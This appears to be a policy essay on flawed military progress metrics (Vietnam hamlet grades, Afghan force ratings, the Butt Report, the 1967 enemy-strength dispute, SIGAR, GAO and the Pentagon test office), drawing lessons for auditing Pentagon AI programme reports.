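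Once a month, the American adviser in each district graded every hamlet there on 18 indicators, using a worksheet that described each grade from E (worst) to A (best). Nine indicators covered security, such as attacks on the hamlet, the guerrillas' political network and the local defenses. The other nine covered development, such as schooling, medical care and public works. For example, a hamlet earned a C in education if the government primary school enrolled no more than three-quarters of its children, and a B if the school enrolled at least 90%. The adviser also gave a confidence level, from 1 to 5, for each group of three indicators.

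The scoring turned the letters into numbers, from 1 for an E to 5 for an A, and added up all 18.

| Total | Grade | Official category |
|---|---|---|
| 81–90 | A | Relatively secure |
| 63–80 | B | Relatively secure |
| 45–62 | C | Relatively secure |
| 27–44 | D | Contested |
| 18–26 | E | Contested |
| Not scored | VC | Controlled by the Viet Cong |

A clinic therefore counted as much as the absence of attacks. Headquarters in Saigon explained the grades with the example of a hamlet that had good security and poor development, shown below as Hamlet 1. Hamlet 2 is invented and has the same grades reversed.

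| | Hamlet 1 | Hamlet 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Security grades | 3 A, 4 B, 2 C | 2 C, 4 D, 3 E |
| Security points | 37 | 17 |
| Development grades | 2 C, 4 D, 3 E | 3 A, 4 B, 2 C |
| Development points | 17 | 37 |
| Total | 54 | 54 |
| Grade | C | C |

Both hamlets are rated "relatively secure", even though people sleep safely in Hamlet 1 and guerrillas may still collect taxes from people in Hamlet 2. Hamlet 2 does have a proper school, which Hamlet 1 lacks. Cases as extreme as Hamlet 2 were probably rare, because public works are hard to run under fire, but the way the ratings were calculated allowed them.

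For the national figure, analysts divided the population of all the A, B and C hamlets by the total population. This step could also produce apparent progress that had little to do with security. Suppose a district has 20 hamlets of 1,000 people each. Ten are relatively secure, six score 44 points each, one short of the threshold, and four score lower. If a full-time medical team arrives in each of the six and raises one indicator from D to C, all six reach the threshold. The secure share rises from 50% to 80%, although the guerrillas haven't moved. The share also rises when people flee. If the war instead drives 4,000 villagers from contested hamlets to a secure town in the same district, the share rises from 50% to 70%.

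The monthly reports also gave separate grades for security and development, so a careful reader could have told the two hamlets apart. The public heard mostly about the percentage, which officials put at about 67% in January 1968. At the end of that month, communist forces attacked more than 100 towns and cities in the Tet Offensive. The percentage then fell by several points, which suggests that advisers did report bad news, but the earlier figures had not indicated that an attack was coming.

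### Testing the advisers' grades

By then the Army had paid a contractor, the Simulmatics Corporation, to test the system. *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (Pool, Fowler and colleagues, 1968) compared the advisers' grades with the views of other people who knew the hamlets. From August 1967, the study's teams questioned advisers in 40 districts, promising them anonymity. In 28 of those districts, students from Saigon University separately interviewed 543 villagers and 66 hamlet officials, and analysts turned their answers into grades on the same scale.

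This method could show whether observers agreed, but not whether any of them was right. The students also could not work in hamlets graded E or held by the Viet Cong. The results below are correlations, where 1 means two sets of grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Advisers' grades compared with those of | Security | Development | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamlet chiefs | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
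| The study's analysts | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Villagers | Too little information | Too little information | 0.07 |

Pool and colleagues judged the system "basically sound" for districts and for the whole country, partly because most of the advisers' overall grades fell within one letter of the independent ones. That is a lenient test on a five-letter scale. When they compared the advisers' grades with the villagers', 68.9% of hamlets passed, but chance alone would have produced 66.8%. The correlations are better evidence, and they support the study's narrower conclusion that advisers were fairly reliable on security and much less so on development.

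Agreement was among the worst on the worksheet's question about misconduct by American, allied and South Vietnamese forces that had damaged relations with the hamlet. The advisers' answers had a correlation of about zero with those of villagers, chiefs and analysts alike. The advisers may have seldom heard of such incidents, or they may have preferred not to write them down. Either way, nobody in Saigon could have learned from these answers where troops were mistreating people.

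Workload was part of the problem. An adviser with 50 hamlets had 900 indicators to grade. Advisers took just over 12 hours on average to complete the monthly report, or about 49 seconds per indicator. They gathered information throughout the month and could leave many grades unchanged, so the grading was less careless than that figure suggests. But advisers also tended to see less of their districts when security was poor. Of the 11 who considered their district's security poor, seven visited fewer than 60% of their hamlets in a month, compared with six of the other 28. For hamlets they didn't visit, advisers depended on reports, many of them from South Vietnamese officials whose own work the grades reflected.

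The instructions caused further errors. Some advisers gave a hamlet an E for medical care because no mobile medical team visited it, even though a good government clinic was a short ride away. Others objected that Catholic schools did not count. Seven in ten advisers found it hard to translate what they saw into the worksheet's terms. Advisers who had studied Vietnamese agreed with the analysts in 14 of 16 districts, compared with 6 of 12 for those who had not.

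The study found little sign that careers depended on the grades, as they had on the body count. Provincial officials denied using the grades in performance reviews, and only one of the 40 advisers admitted to considering how his superior would react to them. Two said that a South Vietnamese official had pressed them, unsuccessfully, to change a grade. This evidence is fairly weak, because people don't readily admit to shading reports, even anonymously. The advisers' grades were also more than one letter higher than the analysts' in seven of the 28 districts, and more than one letter lower in just one. Yet the more optimistic advisers had often served longest in their districts and used the most sources, so they may have known something the analysts didn't, or grown attached to their own work.

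Pool and colleagues worried that if senior officers took the grades more seriously, advisers might hear a demand for accuracy as "a call to show progress". They wanted performance reviews to reward candor. They also proposed that an adviser put an asterisk beside any grade that had changed only because the adviser now understood the hamlet better. Without the asterisk, a reader in Saigon would take a corrected mistake for a real change in the hamlet. Grades could also change because the form did, which probably explains much of the movement in June 1967. Headquarters had revised the worksheet in May, and grades changed in between 68% and 91% of the sampled districts in June, depending on the region. In most regions the proportion was far lower in the following months.

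### The 1970 redesign

The Pentagon's analysts responded by taking the grading away from the advisers. In the version that became official in 1970, an adviser answered factual questions and a computer calculated the grade. The *Data Appendix* to a later economic study includes some of the questions. One asked whether any households had access to motor vehicles and offered four answers, from none to more than 40%. Another asked whether farmland lay uncultivated, and if so, whether bad security was the main reason.

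The computer combined the answers by a Bayesian method, which means that it treated each answer as evidence for or against a grade. Experts supplied the judgments about how strong the evidence was. Here is the principle with invented numbers. Suppose experts believe that guerrillas collect taxes in 10% of secure hamlets and 60% of contested ones. If a hamlet had an even chance of being secure, and its adviser reports that guerrillas collected taxes there last month, the chance becomes:

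0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.60) ≈ 14%

The next answer then raises or lowers that figure. Two advisers who report the same facts now get the same grade, whatever their temperament. An adviser can still misreport a fact, but has more trouble steering the final grade. However, fewer people can explain the result. A district adviser could check the old total by hand, but could hardly check how a computer weighs 169 answers.

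In January 1971 the analysts changed the weights to emphasize political factors more, such as terrorism and the guerrillas' political network. A hamlet's rating could therefore rise or fall that month even if nothing had happened there. But the Pentagon had kept the original answers, so analysts could rescore earlier months with the new weights.

A Pentagon task force built a different measure from about ten of the same answers. It sorted hamlets by who controlled them, and certain signs of Viet Cong activity were enough to keep a hamlet from being classed as government-controlled. Under such a rule, Hamlet 2 would not be rated secure, because no number of clinics can make up for guerrillas who enter and leave freely.

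After the American advisers left, South Vietnamese officials supplied the answers, so the government was reporting on its own success. The last reports date from January 1974.

### What later researchers found in the data

Later research suggests that the hamlet grades had some value, although critics of the war often treat them as another example of worthless Vietnam statistics. *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam* (Kalyvas and Kocher, 2009) used the data to study why armed groups kill civilians, and found that killings varied with how much control each side had over a place, as existing theories predicted. Random or invented answers would have been unlikely to produce that pattern. However, the same adviser often reported both the violence and the signs of control, so an adviser's general impression of a hamlet could have influenced both.

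*Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention* (Dell and Querubin, 2017) avoided some of this problem by using the way the computer program rounded its scores. The program calculated a security score between 1 and 5 but printed only the nearest whole number. A hamlet at 2.49 appeared as a 2 and one at 2.51 as a 3, though they were practically identical. Air Force planners used the printed score as one factor in choosing where to bomb, and hamlets just below a cutoff were significantly more likely to be hit. Dell and Querubin could therefore estimate the effects of the bombing by comparing hamlets on either side of the cutoffs.

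The bombing made matters worse for the United States. In a village that went from no bombing to the average amount, the probability of having a local guerrilla squad rose by 27 percentage points, compared with an average of 38%. Opinion surveys and separate military records showed the same pattern, which is good evidence that the hamlet answers reflected real events. The damage also lowered a hamlet's next security score, which made further bombing more likely. A rounding error in the score could therefore lead to bombing that then made the score seem correct.

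These findings apply to comparisons between hamlets, mostly using the factual answers collected after the redesign. They don't show that the national percentage could predict the outcome of the war. By the end of 1970, the official share of people in relatively secure hamlets was above 90%, and much of the improvement was probably real. But the questions dealt with guerrillas and local government, and North Vietnam won in 1975 with regular divisions, tanks and artillery, against an army that had less American support than before.

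### Rating the Afghan army and police

From 2005, the US military and its allies rated the Afghan units they were training on a scale called the Capability Milestone, whose top rating went to units that could supposedly operate independently. Congress created the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to investigate how the United States spent its money in Afghanistan. SIGAR's *Actions Needed to Improve the Reliability of Afghan Security Force Assessments* (2010) concluded that the scale did not give "reliable or consistent assessments". The quoted words come from a later SIGAR report, as quoted in emptywheel's *SIGAR Widely Cited 352000 ANSF Force Size Is Not Validated* (2013).

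One weakness of the scale was that it measured what trainers could supply. Dawn's *Afghan forces overrated* (2010), citing a Financial Times preview of the audit, reported that ratings depended more on things like equipment and training than on ability to fight. A police unit with all its trucks and radios could score well before anyone knew whether it would hold a checkpoint.

Ratings also often failed to last. The news agency IPS reported that 67 of 101 police units with the top rating had slipped back within a year. Some may never have deserved the rating, and others may have declined later, when mentors left or the fighting grew worse. A few may have been lucky on the day they were assessed, but two-thirds is too many to attribute to luck if the rating was reliable. A commander who withdrew mentors because of the rating would have made a serious mistake.

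Lieutenant General William Caldwell, who ran the training effort, replied that the audit used six-month-old data and overlooked recent progress, according to PBS's *Report on Afghan Forces*. Both points may have been fair, but they don't explain why so many units had lost the top rating.

Caldwell's objection also shows the trainers' awkward position. They supplied many of the ratings that it was their job to raise. A trainer who reported no improvement after a year was admitting that the year had been wasted. Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who advised commanders on counterinsurgency in 2013 and 2014, later told government interviewers that "every data point was altered to present the best picture possible". The Washington Post published the interview in its Afghanistan Papers in 2019. This is one officer's recollection, and surely too sweeping, but it is consistent with the trainers' incentive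 to report improvement.

The rating scale kept changing. In 2010 the command replaced the Capability Milestone with the Commander's Unit Assessment Tool. A year later it changed the name of the top rating from "independent" to "independent with advisors". GAO told Congress in 2012 that such changes were partly responsible for the growing number of units at the top. The command introduced new systems in 2013 and 2015. Together, the changes made it nearly impossible for an outsider to tell whether a unit had improved between 2009 and 2015, though each may have had a good reason and SIGAR had asked for improvements.

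As American troops left, fewer people could check the ratings. In 2014 SIGAR warned that the command would have to rely on Afghan forces to rate themselves and that the Pentagon had no plan for "collecting, validating, analyzing, and reporting" the results, according to *Watchdog Calls Grades for Afghan Forces Bogus* (2014). South Vietnam's officials had taken over the hamlet reports in much the same way.

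The public then lost access to most of the figures. In October 2014 the command classified its summary of the Afghan forces' capability. In 2017, at the Afghan government's request, it also restricted figures on casualties, troop strength and unit performance. A separate measure, the share of districts under government control or influence, had fallen from 72% in late 2015 to about 54% in October 2018. The command then stopped producing it, saying it had little value for the commander's decisions. Some secrecy was reasonable, since the Taliban could use a list of weak units to choose targets. That reasoning is harder to apply to a national percentage, and it doesn't explain why the command stopped calculating one.

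### What the ratings missed in 2021

The Taliban captured their first provincial capital on 6 August 2021 and entered Kabul nine days later. The ratings had shown some signs of weakness. In December 2012 the Pentagon reported that only one of the Afghan army's 23 brigades could operate without air support or other help from the United States and its allies. Data showing the decline in government-held districts were public until 2018. Anyone who read past the headline numbers could see that the army depended heavily on foreign aircraft, mechanics and money.

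But the ratings described units that still had this help. A brigade that fought well with American jets overhead might deserve its rating, but readers could learn little from it about how the brigade would fight without air support. No scale of equipment and training could measure whether soldiers would keep fighting once they believed their government was finished. SIGAR concluded in 2022 that the single most important cause of the collapse was the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors, under President Trump's 2020 agreement with the Taliban and President Biden's 2021 announcement. Better ratings would not have prevented that decision, but they might have given leaders a more realistic idea of how little time the Afghan army had.

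AI demonstrations can have the same hidden condition. If users try a planning aid with the vendor's engineers beside them and a network that never fails, the score reflects that support as well as the aid itself. A unit that will have to work without that support needs a separate rating.

### Checking a monthly AI report

The Pentagon's monthly AI reports are likely to face some of these problems because the AI office reports on projects it launched itself. Readers can start by asking where each number came from. The Vietnam files recorded whether an American or South Vietnamese official had visited a hamlet that month. An AI report could similarly show whether anyone from outside the project had watched the system in use, and whether a figure came from a server log, a vendor, the project's leader or a user. A confidence level alone is less helpful. More than half of the advisers in Vietnam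 thought theirs had little value because its definition was so ambiguous.

Any combined score also needs to come with its parts and their weights. Hegseth wanted projects ranked by speed and impact. Suppose Project A scores 5 for speed and 2 for impact, while Project B scores 2 and 4. With equal weights, A has the higher average, 3.5 to 3. If impact counts double, B has the higher average, 3.3 to 3. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which project ranks first, perhaps without meaning to, and a deputy secretary who sees only the ranking can't tell that the order depends on the weights.

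It is harder to tell from a single report whether people are penalized for reporting bad news, but a series of reports can show signs of it. If 40 projects each have an independent 10% chance of a real setback in a given month, the chance that none of them has one is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 1.5%. An office that oversees that many projects and reports no setbacks for several months in a row is either very lucky or not hearing about them. A reader should also find out whether the last project leader who reported a serious fault got help or just dropped in the ranking.

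Changes of definition can be hard to notice, especially when a term like "cycle time" was never clearly defined. Suppose an office takes 90 days to field a new model, counting from its public release. If it later starts the clock when security reviewers approve the model, 65 days after release, the figure drops to 25 days, but troops still wait 90. The office can easily make such a change visible by reporting the old and new figures side by side for several months, much as the Pentagon calculated the new hamlet scores in a trial during 1969 before relying on them. It can also mark corrections with something like the asterisk that the Simulmatics team proposed.

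The later research on Vietnam was possible only because the Pentagon kept more than the percentages. It transferred 12 computer files to the National Archives in 1976, and archivists have since converted them twice because the original format became obsolete. One file still contains about 224 records that nobody can interpret, because the documentation is missing. AI records could become useless much sooner. To investigate a bad recommendation a year later, an analyst would need the input, the output, the exact version of the model, its instructions and the officer's decision. If the vendor has withdrawn that version, nobody can run the case again. These records matter even more if staff use AI to draft the monthly report, as Michael has suggested for reports to Congress, because a fluent summary can make a gap in the data hard to notice.

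Organizations also often grade their own AI maturity, usually on a scale of about five levels from beginner to expert. These grades have most of the weaknesses already described. An office might give itself 5 each for computing, data and staff training, 4 for leadership and 1 for testing. Its average of 4 sounds advanced, even though the office barely knows whether its systems work. A veto like the one in the Pentagon task force's measure would hold the office at level 1 until it could test its systems properly.

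Someone still has to check the answers, but a sample is enough to start. If 100 offices claim the top level, inspectors can pick 20 at random and ask each to demonstrate something it says it can do, such as finding last month's errors or returning to an earlier version of a model. If five of the 20 fail, the share of all 100 that would fail is plausibly between a tenth and a half. Even from that wide range, a defense secretary would learn more than from 100 unverified claims of success.

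## Having outsiders check the numbers

Inspectors can prove a number wrong and still have no power to make anyone act on the finding. In 1941 a British civil servant showed that most night bombers were missing their targets by miles, and within a month the head of the air force had promised to fix the problem. In 1967 the CIA had good reason to think that the US command in Vietnam was undercounting the enemy, but it endorsed a low figure anyway. SIGAR, the inspector general for Afghan reconstruction, criticized the war effort for more than a decade without changing much of it. None of these checkers could stop a raid, an estimate or a purchase, so their effect depended largely on whether somebody powerful wanted the answer.

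### The Butt Report

German fighters shot down so many British bombers by day that Bomber Command switched mainly to flying at night. Its navigators worked out their position largely from speed, course and time in the air. After landing, crews told an intelligence officer whether they had attacked the target, and planners relied heavily on these claims. In January 1941 the air force adopted a plan to destroy 17 German synthetic oil plants in four months, assuming that half the bombers would find their target.

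Senior officers already had evidence against that assumption. Three months earlier Richard Peirse, the head of Bomber Command, had estimated that only one bomber in three found its target on shorter flights, and one in five on longer ones. Photographs from Christmas Eve showed no major damage to two oil plants on which nearly 300 bombers had supposedly dropped 262 tons of high explosive. The air force sent the findings to its chief, Charles Portal, the day before he submitted the oil plan, but he assured Prime Minister Winston Churchill that the plan was based on actual experience of night bombing.

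Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted the crews' claims and asked David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet's secretariat, to check them. By then some bombers carried cameras. Butt examined 633 photographs from night raids in June and July 1941 and compared the place each one showed with the target the crew had reported attacking. He counted any aircraft within five miles as having reached its target. This was generous, since a circle that size covers nearly 80 square miles and may be mostly open country. On 18 August he reported that only about a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking had come that close.

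| Raids | Claimed attacks that came within five miles |
|---|---|
| All | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr, a hazy industrial region | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

These figures exclude crews who turned back or admitted they had not attacked. Including these crews lowers the overall share to about one in five, according to *BDA*, a history of bomb damage assessment (Ehlers 2005).

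Peirse found the result hard to believe, because bombing that bad could not have caused the damage he thought his crews had done. His senior staff officer, Robert Saundby, objected that the weather had been unusually poor and that the photographs covered only a tenth of the flights. Saundby also suggested that squadron commanders gave cameras to the crews they trusted least. Arthur Harris, who took over Bomber Command in 1942, later said the commanders gave them to their best crews.

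A random sample of 600 flights would have made Butt's estimate of a third accurate to within about four percentage points, so the sample size was not a serious weakness. The choice of crews was a fairer objection, but even if the crews without cameras had done twice as well, more than a third of all claimed attacks would still have missed by over five miles. Butt himself pointed out that crews had taken nearly half the photographs at some moment other than bomb release.

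On 3 September Churchill sent the report to Portal, called it "a very serious paper" and asked for proposals. Portal thought the figures might be far off, but he replied eight days later that night bombing was perhaps the air force's greatest operational problem. That month Bomber Command set up a section of scientists to analyze its raids. Ehlers credits Butt's work for this. But the Royal Air Force's own history, *Operational Research in the R.A.F.*, records that Peirse had asked for such a section in August, so he may have wanted one even without Butt's report.

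The new section could see all records of past raids, and its head could go directly to the commander. Its scientists also helped explain Butt's result. In a sample of 178 flights from 1941, they found that 61% of the navigators had not confirmed their position even once by landmark, radio or stars. Gee, a radio navigation aid already in development, entered service in March 1942, and specially trained crews began marking targets with flares that August.

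Butt's findings also strengthened the case for bombing whole cities, which are much easier to hit than oil plants. The air force had begun moving toward this before August. In September Portal proposed destroying 43 German towns, home to 15 million people, with 4,000 heavy bombers. Churchill answered that it was "very disputable" whether bombing could decide the war. Portal replied that Britain would then need a new strategy, and Churchill let the build-up continue. By 1945 Allied raids had killed several hundred thousand German civilians. Butt had shown that the bombers could not hit factories at night, but that did not mean they should aim at towns. The scientist Henry Tizard argued instead for a smaller bomber force.

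### The enemy-strength dispute

Westmoreland's strategy of attrition in Vietnam required counting living enemies as well as dead ones. In May 1967 his headquarters put enemy strength at 292,000, while the CIA thought the total was probably around 500,000. Sam Adams, the CIA analyst who had studied the question most closely, had estimated 600,000.

The two sides largely agreed about regular troops but disagreed about irregulars, who included guerrillas, village self-defense militia and secret militia in areas the government held. The command had kept its figure for irregulars at 112,760 for more than a year and a half. CIA analysts worked from captured documents and thought the true number might exceed 300,000. The command replied that the evidence on part-time militia was thin and that these militia mattered little in battle. The analysts answered that the enemy relied on them and sometimes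 sent them into combat.

Defense Secretary McNamara had come to doubt the command's claims of progress, and in April he had asked the CIA for regular independent estimates. But the CIA's director, Richard Helms, wanted a single figure that civilian and military intelligence could both sign. The agencies met in Honolulu in February, at CIA headquarters in August and in Saigon in September. According to the historian Jake Blood, they seemed close to agreement early on, until the command's intelligence staff got new leaders.

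Harold Ford describes the Saigon meeting in the CIA's own history, *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*. George Carver, who led the visiting team, cabled Helms that the command was stonewalling, "obviously under orders" to keep the total below 300,000. Creighton Abrams, Westmoreland's deputy, and Robert Komer, who ran the pacification program, argued against the higher figure without addressing whether it was true. Abrams had warned in August that "we have been projecting an image of success" and that reporters would draw a gloomy conclusion from a higher figure. Komer told Carver that counting the irregulars would produce a "politically unacceptable total over 400,000".

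After three days Carver gave in. Witnesses disagree about whether Helms ordered him to. Under the compromise, the agencies would publish no figure for the militia.

| Date | Estimate | Enemy strength | Part-time militia |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1966 | National estimate | 285,000–305,000 | Included |
| May 1967 | US command | 292,000 | Included, at an old figure |
| May 1967 | CIA | About 500,000 | Included |
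| September 1967 | Saigon compromise | 249,000, plus 85,000 political cadres | Left out |
| November 1967 | National estimate | At most 208,000 | Left out |

A reader who compared the two national estimates would have seen enemy strength fall by almost 100,000 in 16 months, but much of the drop came from leaving people out of the count. The later estimate explained that its categories were different, but only deep in the text. A week after its release, and about ten weeks before the Tet Offensive began, Westmoreland told reporters that the enemy's strength was steadily declining.

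Leaving out the militia also made attrition look more effective. Suppose the command counts 240,000 enemy fighters and reports 90,000 enemy dead in a year. The enemy seems to have lost 38% of its force. But if 30,000 of the dead were militiamen, who were not included in the 240,000, the counted force lost 25%.

Some CIA officials defended the compromise. R. Jack Smith, who headed the agency's analysts, thought it would have been dishonest to insist on a high figure that rested on "spongy" evidence. Carver argued that the enemy's failure to follow up the Tet attacks showed that the agreed figures were roughly right. Part-time militia are hard to count, and reasonable people could have left them out of a total. But Colonel Daniel Graham, who had defended the command's figure in Saigon, later admitted that he had never believed it and had done so because it was "the command position". The use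 of a ceiling also suggests that this was not just an honest disagreement over definitions.

In 1975 Adams made the dispute public in *Harper's*. The historian Edwin Moïse says the article accused military intelligence of deliberately underestimating the enemy to maintain optimism. CBS repeated the charge in a 1982 documentary, and Westmoreland sued the network for $120 million. Two of his former intelligence officers, Joseph McChristian and Gaines Hawkins, testified that the ceiling had been political and that the true number was almost certainly much higher. Westmoreland dropped the suit in February 1985, shortly before it would have gone to the jury, so no court ruled on whether he had deceived anyone. CBS paid him nothing and stated that it had never meant to call him disloyal. An internal CBS review had already concluded that the program did not prove a conspiracy. Ford reaches the narrower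 and better-supported conclusion that political considerations settled the figure, regardless of the evidence.

### SIGAR in Afghanistan

SIGAR had much more formal power than Butt or the CIA's analysts. The president appointed its head, who answered to the secretaries of state and defense, but neither secretary could legally block an audit. SIGAR reported to Congress every quarter and published most of its work. Its staff could inspect buildings, trace payments and investigate crimes.

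But SIGAR had little data of its own on the most important question, whether Afghan forces could fight. It relied on ratings and casualty figures from the command that trained them. It also had less access to information than the law suggested. In 2022 SIGAR told Congress that the State Department and the US aid agency were refusing to hand over information, and that it could no longer account fully for American spending.

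The 2013 audit *Afghan Special Mission Wing* shows how little SIGAR could do about a bad decision. The Pentagon planned to spend $771.8 million on 48 aircraft for an Afghan special operations unit. SIGAR found that the unit had less than a quarter of the people it needed and could not maintain the aircraft, so it recommended suspending the purchase. Pentagon officials disagreed and went ahead.

SIGAR did better with narrower problems. Its investigations led to more than 160 convictions, and by its own count it had saved taxpayers nearly $4 billion by 2023. That is many times what it cost to run, but less than 3% of the roughly $145 billion Congress provided for reconstruction. Officials could cancel a wasteful contract without admitting that the war was going badly. But accepting SIGAR's broader finding, that Afghan forces and institutions would not last without American support, meant reconsidering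 the whole policy, which three successive presidents had reasons to put off.

John Sopko, who led SIGAR from 2012 to 2025, told a House committee in 2020 that "we have created an incentive to almost require people to lie". But an outside reviewer that needs officials to keep talking to it also has a reason to soften its criticism of them. SIGAR interviewed hundreds of officials about the lessons of the war in Afghanistan but left many of their harshest remarks out of its reports, and The Washington Post had to sue to get the interviews.

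### Who can check the AI figures

The same questions apply to the organizations that could check the Pentagon's AI figures today.

| Checker | Who appoints or asks | Own data | Reports to | Must anyone respond? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butt | Churchill's adviser | Air force photographs | Churchill, through the adviser | Not by law, but Churchill insisted |
| CIA, 1967 | McNamara | Captured documents, radio intercepts | The president and senior officials | No; it had to agree on a figure |
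| SIGAR | President | Site visits and payments; little on Afghan units | Congress, two secretaries | Agencies commented but could refuse |
| GAO | President and Senate, for 15 years | Pentagon records, by legal right | Congress | Yes, in writing, but the Pentagon can refuse |
| Pentagon inspector general | President and Senate | Pentagon records, with exceptions | Defense secretary, Congress | Yes, in writing |
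| Congress | Voters | What agencies send or it demands | The public | Yes, if it makes a law or withholds money |
| Outside laboratories | Usually the company that made the model | Their own tests | The company, sometimes the public | No |

GAO has the best mix of independence and access, but follow-up on its recommendations is slow. In a 2022 review of Pentagon AI, GAO made seven recommendations, and the Pentagon accepted all of them. Six are now closed. The seventh was for the Pentagon to define which offices are responsible for what in AI. In August 2026, officials expected to finish that in April 2027, five years after GAO recommended it.

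GAO can close a recommendation without the problem being solved. In the same review, GAO asked for a plan to bring users onto the Joint Common Foundation, a shared platform for building AI. The Pentagon wrote a plan, then dropped the platform in favor of alternatives, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented. That was reasonable, since the need had shifted to other platforms, but it means the number of closed recommendations is another proxy for progress. GAO also closed a recommendation on performance indicators once the Pentagon had described a process for developing them, although that description does not show whether the indicators were any good.

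The Pentagon's inspector general also evaluated the AI office in 2024, intending to assess both its AI policies and how it buys and develops AI. The evaluators found the office's basic policies so overdue that they examined only those and left buying and development for a possible later review. A directive setting out the office's responsibilities, due in June 2022, was still a draft two years later. The office neither agreed nor disagreed with the recommendations, but it did supply one of the missing documents.

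Inspectors general are also easier to remove than the head of GAO. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, along with Sopko and more than a dozen others. The defense secretary can also stop an audit that touches on sensitive operations or intelligence, but must give Congress the reasons. That power could be used to stop an audit of Maven's targeting, though it is unlikely to affect an audit of a chatbot.

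Of these outsiders, only Congress can tie a deadline and funding to a finding. But it has few people who can test software, so it mostly depends on GAO and on what the Pentagon sends. Members may also prefer not to look closely at a program that employs their constituents or that their party's president has praised.

Outside laboratories such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute have the technical skill that auditors often lack. They generally test a model with its maker's permission, and a company that dislikes the results may be less willing to give them access again. They also usually test the model by itself. A vehicle detector or planning aid in military use has its own data, instructions and classified network. A laboratory that has never seen these can say little about how often the whole system fails, and it cannot count the Pentagon's users.

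### When a check changes a decision

The three wartime cases suggest why Butt had more effect than better-equipped checkers, though they are too few to prove a rule. He used evidence that did not depend on the crews' word. He also did not need Peirse's approval, whereas Helms wanted an agreed figure, which gave the command a veto over the CIA's. Finally, Butt's result went to Churchill, who doubted the air force's calculations and could demand an answer from its chief. The Christmas Eve photographs were just as independent, but the officer who received them was about to submit a plan that they contradicted.

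Whether a commander accepted an outside check also depended on the remedies open to him. Portal could respond to Butt by improving navigation and choosing larger targets, and still keep his bombers. When Churchill's doubts threatened the bombing strategy itself, Portal fought back and largely won. Westmoreland had no such way to accept a much higher estimate of enemy strength, because his strategy depended on the enemy running out of men. An outside check therefore seems more likely to change how an organization works than whether it continues.

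By this reasoning, an audit of GenAI.mil's user count should be fairly easy to act on. GAO could draw 1,000 accounts at random from the server logs and check how many belong to different people who came back the following month. If 60% did, the true share would be within about three percentage points of that, and the AI office could easily correct its figure. An audit showing that officers approve Maven's targets too quickly would meet far more resistance, since the remedy might be to strike fewer targets. Before an audit like that, Congress should decide who must respond, by what date, and how much of the response will be public.

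## Giving an independent body power over fielding

Auditors and analysts can only advise, but some safety bodies have the legal power to hold up a weapon, a ship or an aircraft. The Pentagon's test office has limited power of this kind over major weapons programs. The US Navy's submarine safety program and Britain's military aviation regulator have more, and each began after an accident that killed everyone aboard.

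### The test office and the Sergeant York

Until the 1980s the military services largely judged their own weapons, so the officers running a test often belonged to the organization that wanted to buy the weapon. The M16 rifle jammed badly in Vietnam, and one Marine reported that as many as half the rifles failed in a fight, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. In 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 for a separate test office, abbreviated DOT&E, whose director would report to both the defense secretary and Congress. Three years later, after a dispute over unrealistic tests of the Bradley armored vehicle, Congress added live-fire testing to the office's duties.

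Another reason for the 1983 law was the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun meant to protect tanks from helicopters and low-flying jets. It was already doing badly in tests, and at a demonstration in 1982, according to press accounts, its guns swung toward the reviewing stand. The Army had mounted two 40-millimeter guns and a radar adapted from a fighter jet's on an old tank chassis, hoping to save years by combining existing parts and starting production early. *Sergeant York* (1986), a report by Congress's auditors, later criticized this strategy.

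Defense Secretary Weinberger made further orders depend on new tests. In the spring of 1985, Army crews used the gun in mock battles in California and then fired at drones in New Mexico. John Krings, the test office's first director, had started the job only that April. The gun performed somewhat better than the one it was meant to replace, but the newest Soviet helicopters could fire missiles from beyond its range. Weinberger decided the improvement was not worth the cost and canceled the program in August, after the Pentagon had spent about $1.8 billion.

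Krings could not have canceled the gun, and the director still has no legal power to cancel a weapon. Under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, a major program may not start operational testing until the director has approved the test plan and its funding in writing. A computer simulation alone does not count as an operational test. After testing, the director must report whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress and the secretary receive the same report, and the Pentagon may not decide on full production until Congress has received it.

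Production can go ahead even if the report is entirely negative, as it did with the F-35 fighter. The law also does not stop the Pentagon from using a weapon before testing ends, in which case the director only has to send a report "as soon as practicable". The director can therefore delay a program that avoids testing, but not one that fails its tests.

In practice, the office seldom refuses a plan. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) records that the office approved 87 test plans and 28 broader test strategies, often with conditions, and turned down one of each for lack of resources to check the simulations that the tests relied on. The office found only 4 of 11 systems effective, compared with 53% over the previous nine years, but with so few systems, a result that low would occur by chance about one year in five. More worryingly, the office lacked the data for a full assessment in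 10 of 28 evaluations, because the systems were still in early testing or had gone to troops early.

### The 2025 cuts

On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, and ended its contractor support within seven days. In his memo, he blamed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" for slowing the delivery of weapons and put the savings at $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth reshaping Pentagon's weapons testing oversight office, cutting staff positions*. The Pentagon said the change would return the office to the role Congress intended and show more trust in the services. In November, Hegseth said the broader aim was to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk", meaning to take more chances when buying weapons so that troops would not have to wait for them.

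The office's defenders thought its independence was the real issue. Unnamed sources in Albon (2025), *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon*, linked the cuts partly to the office's decision to oversee testing of Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system. No published document confirms this. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary, partly supported Hegseth in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. He called the office valuable but burdensome and thought scaling back its expanded duties might make sense.

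GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published on 30 June, shows how unevenly the office has recovered.

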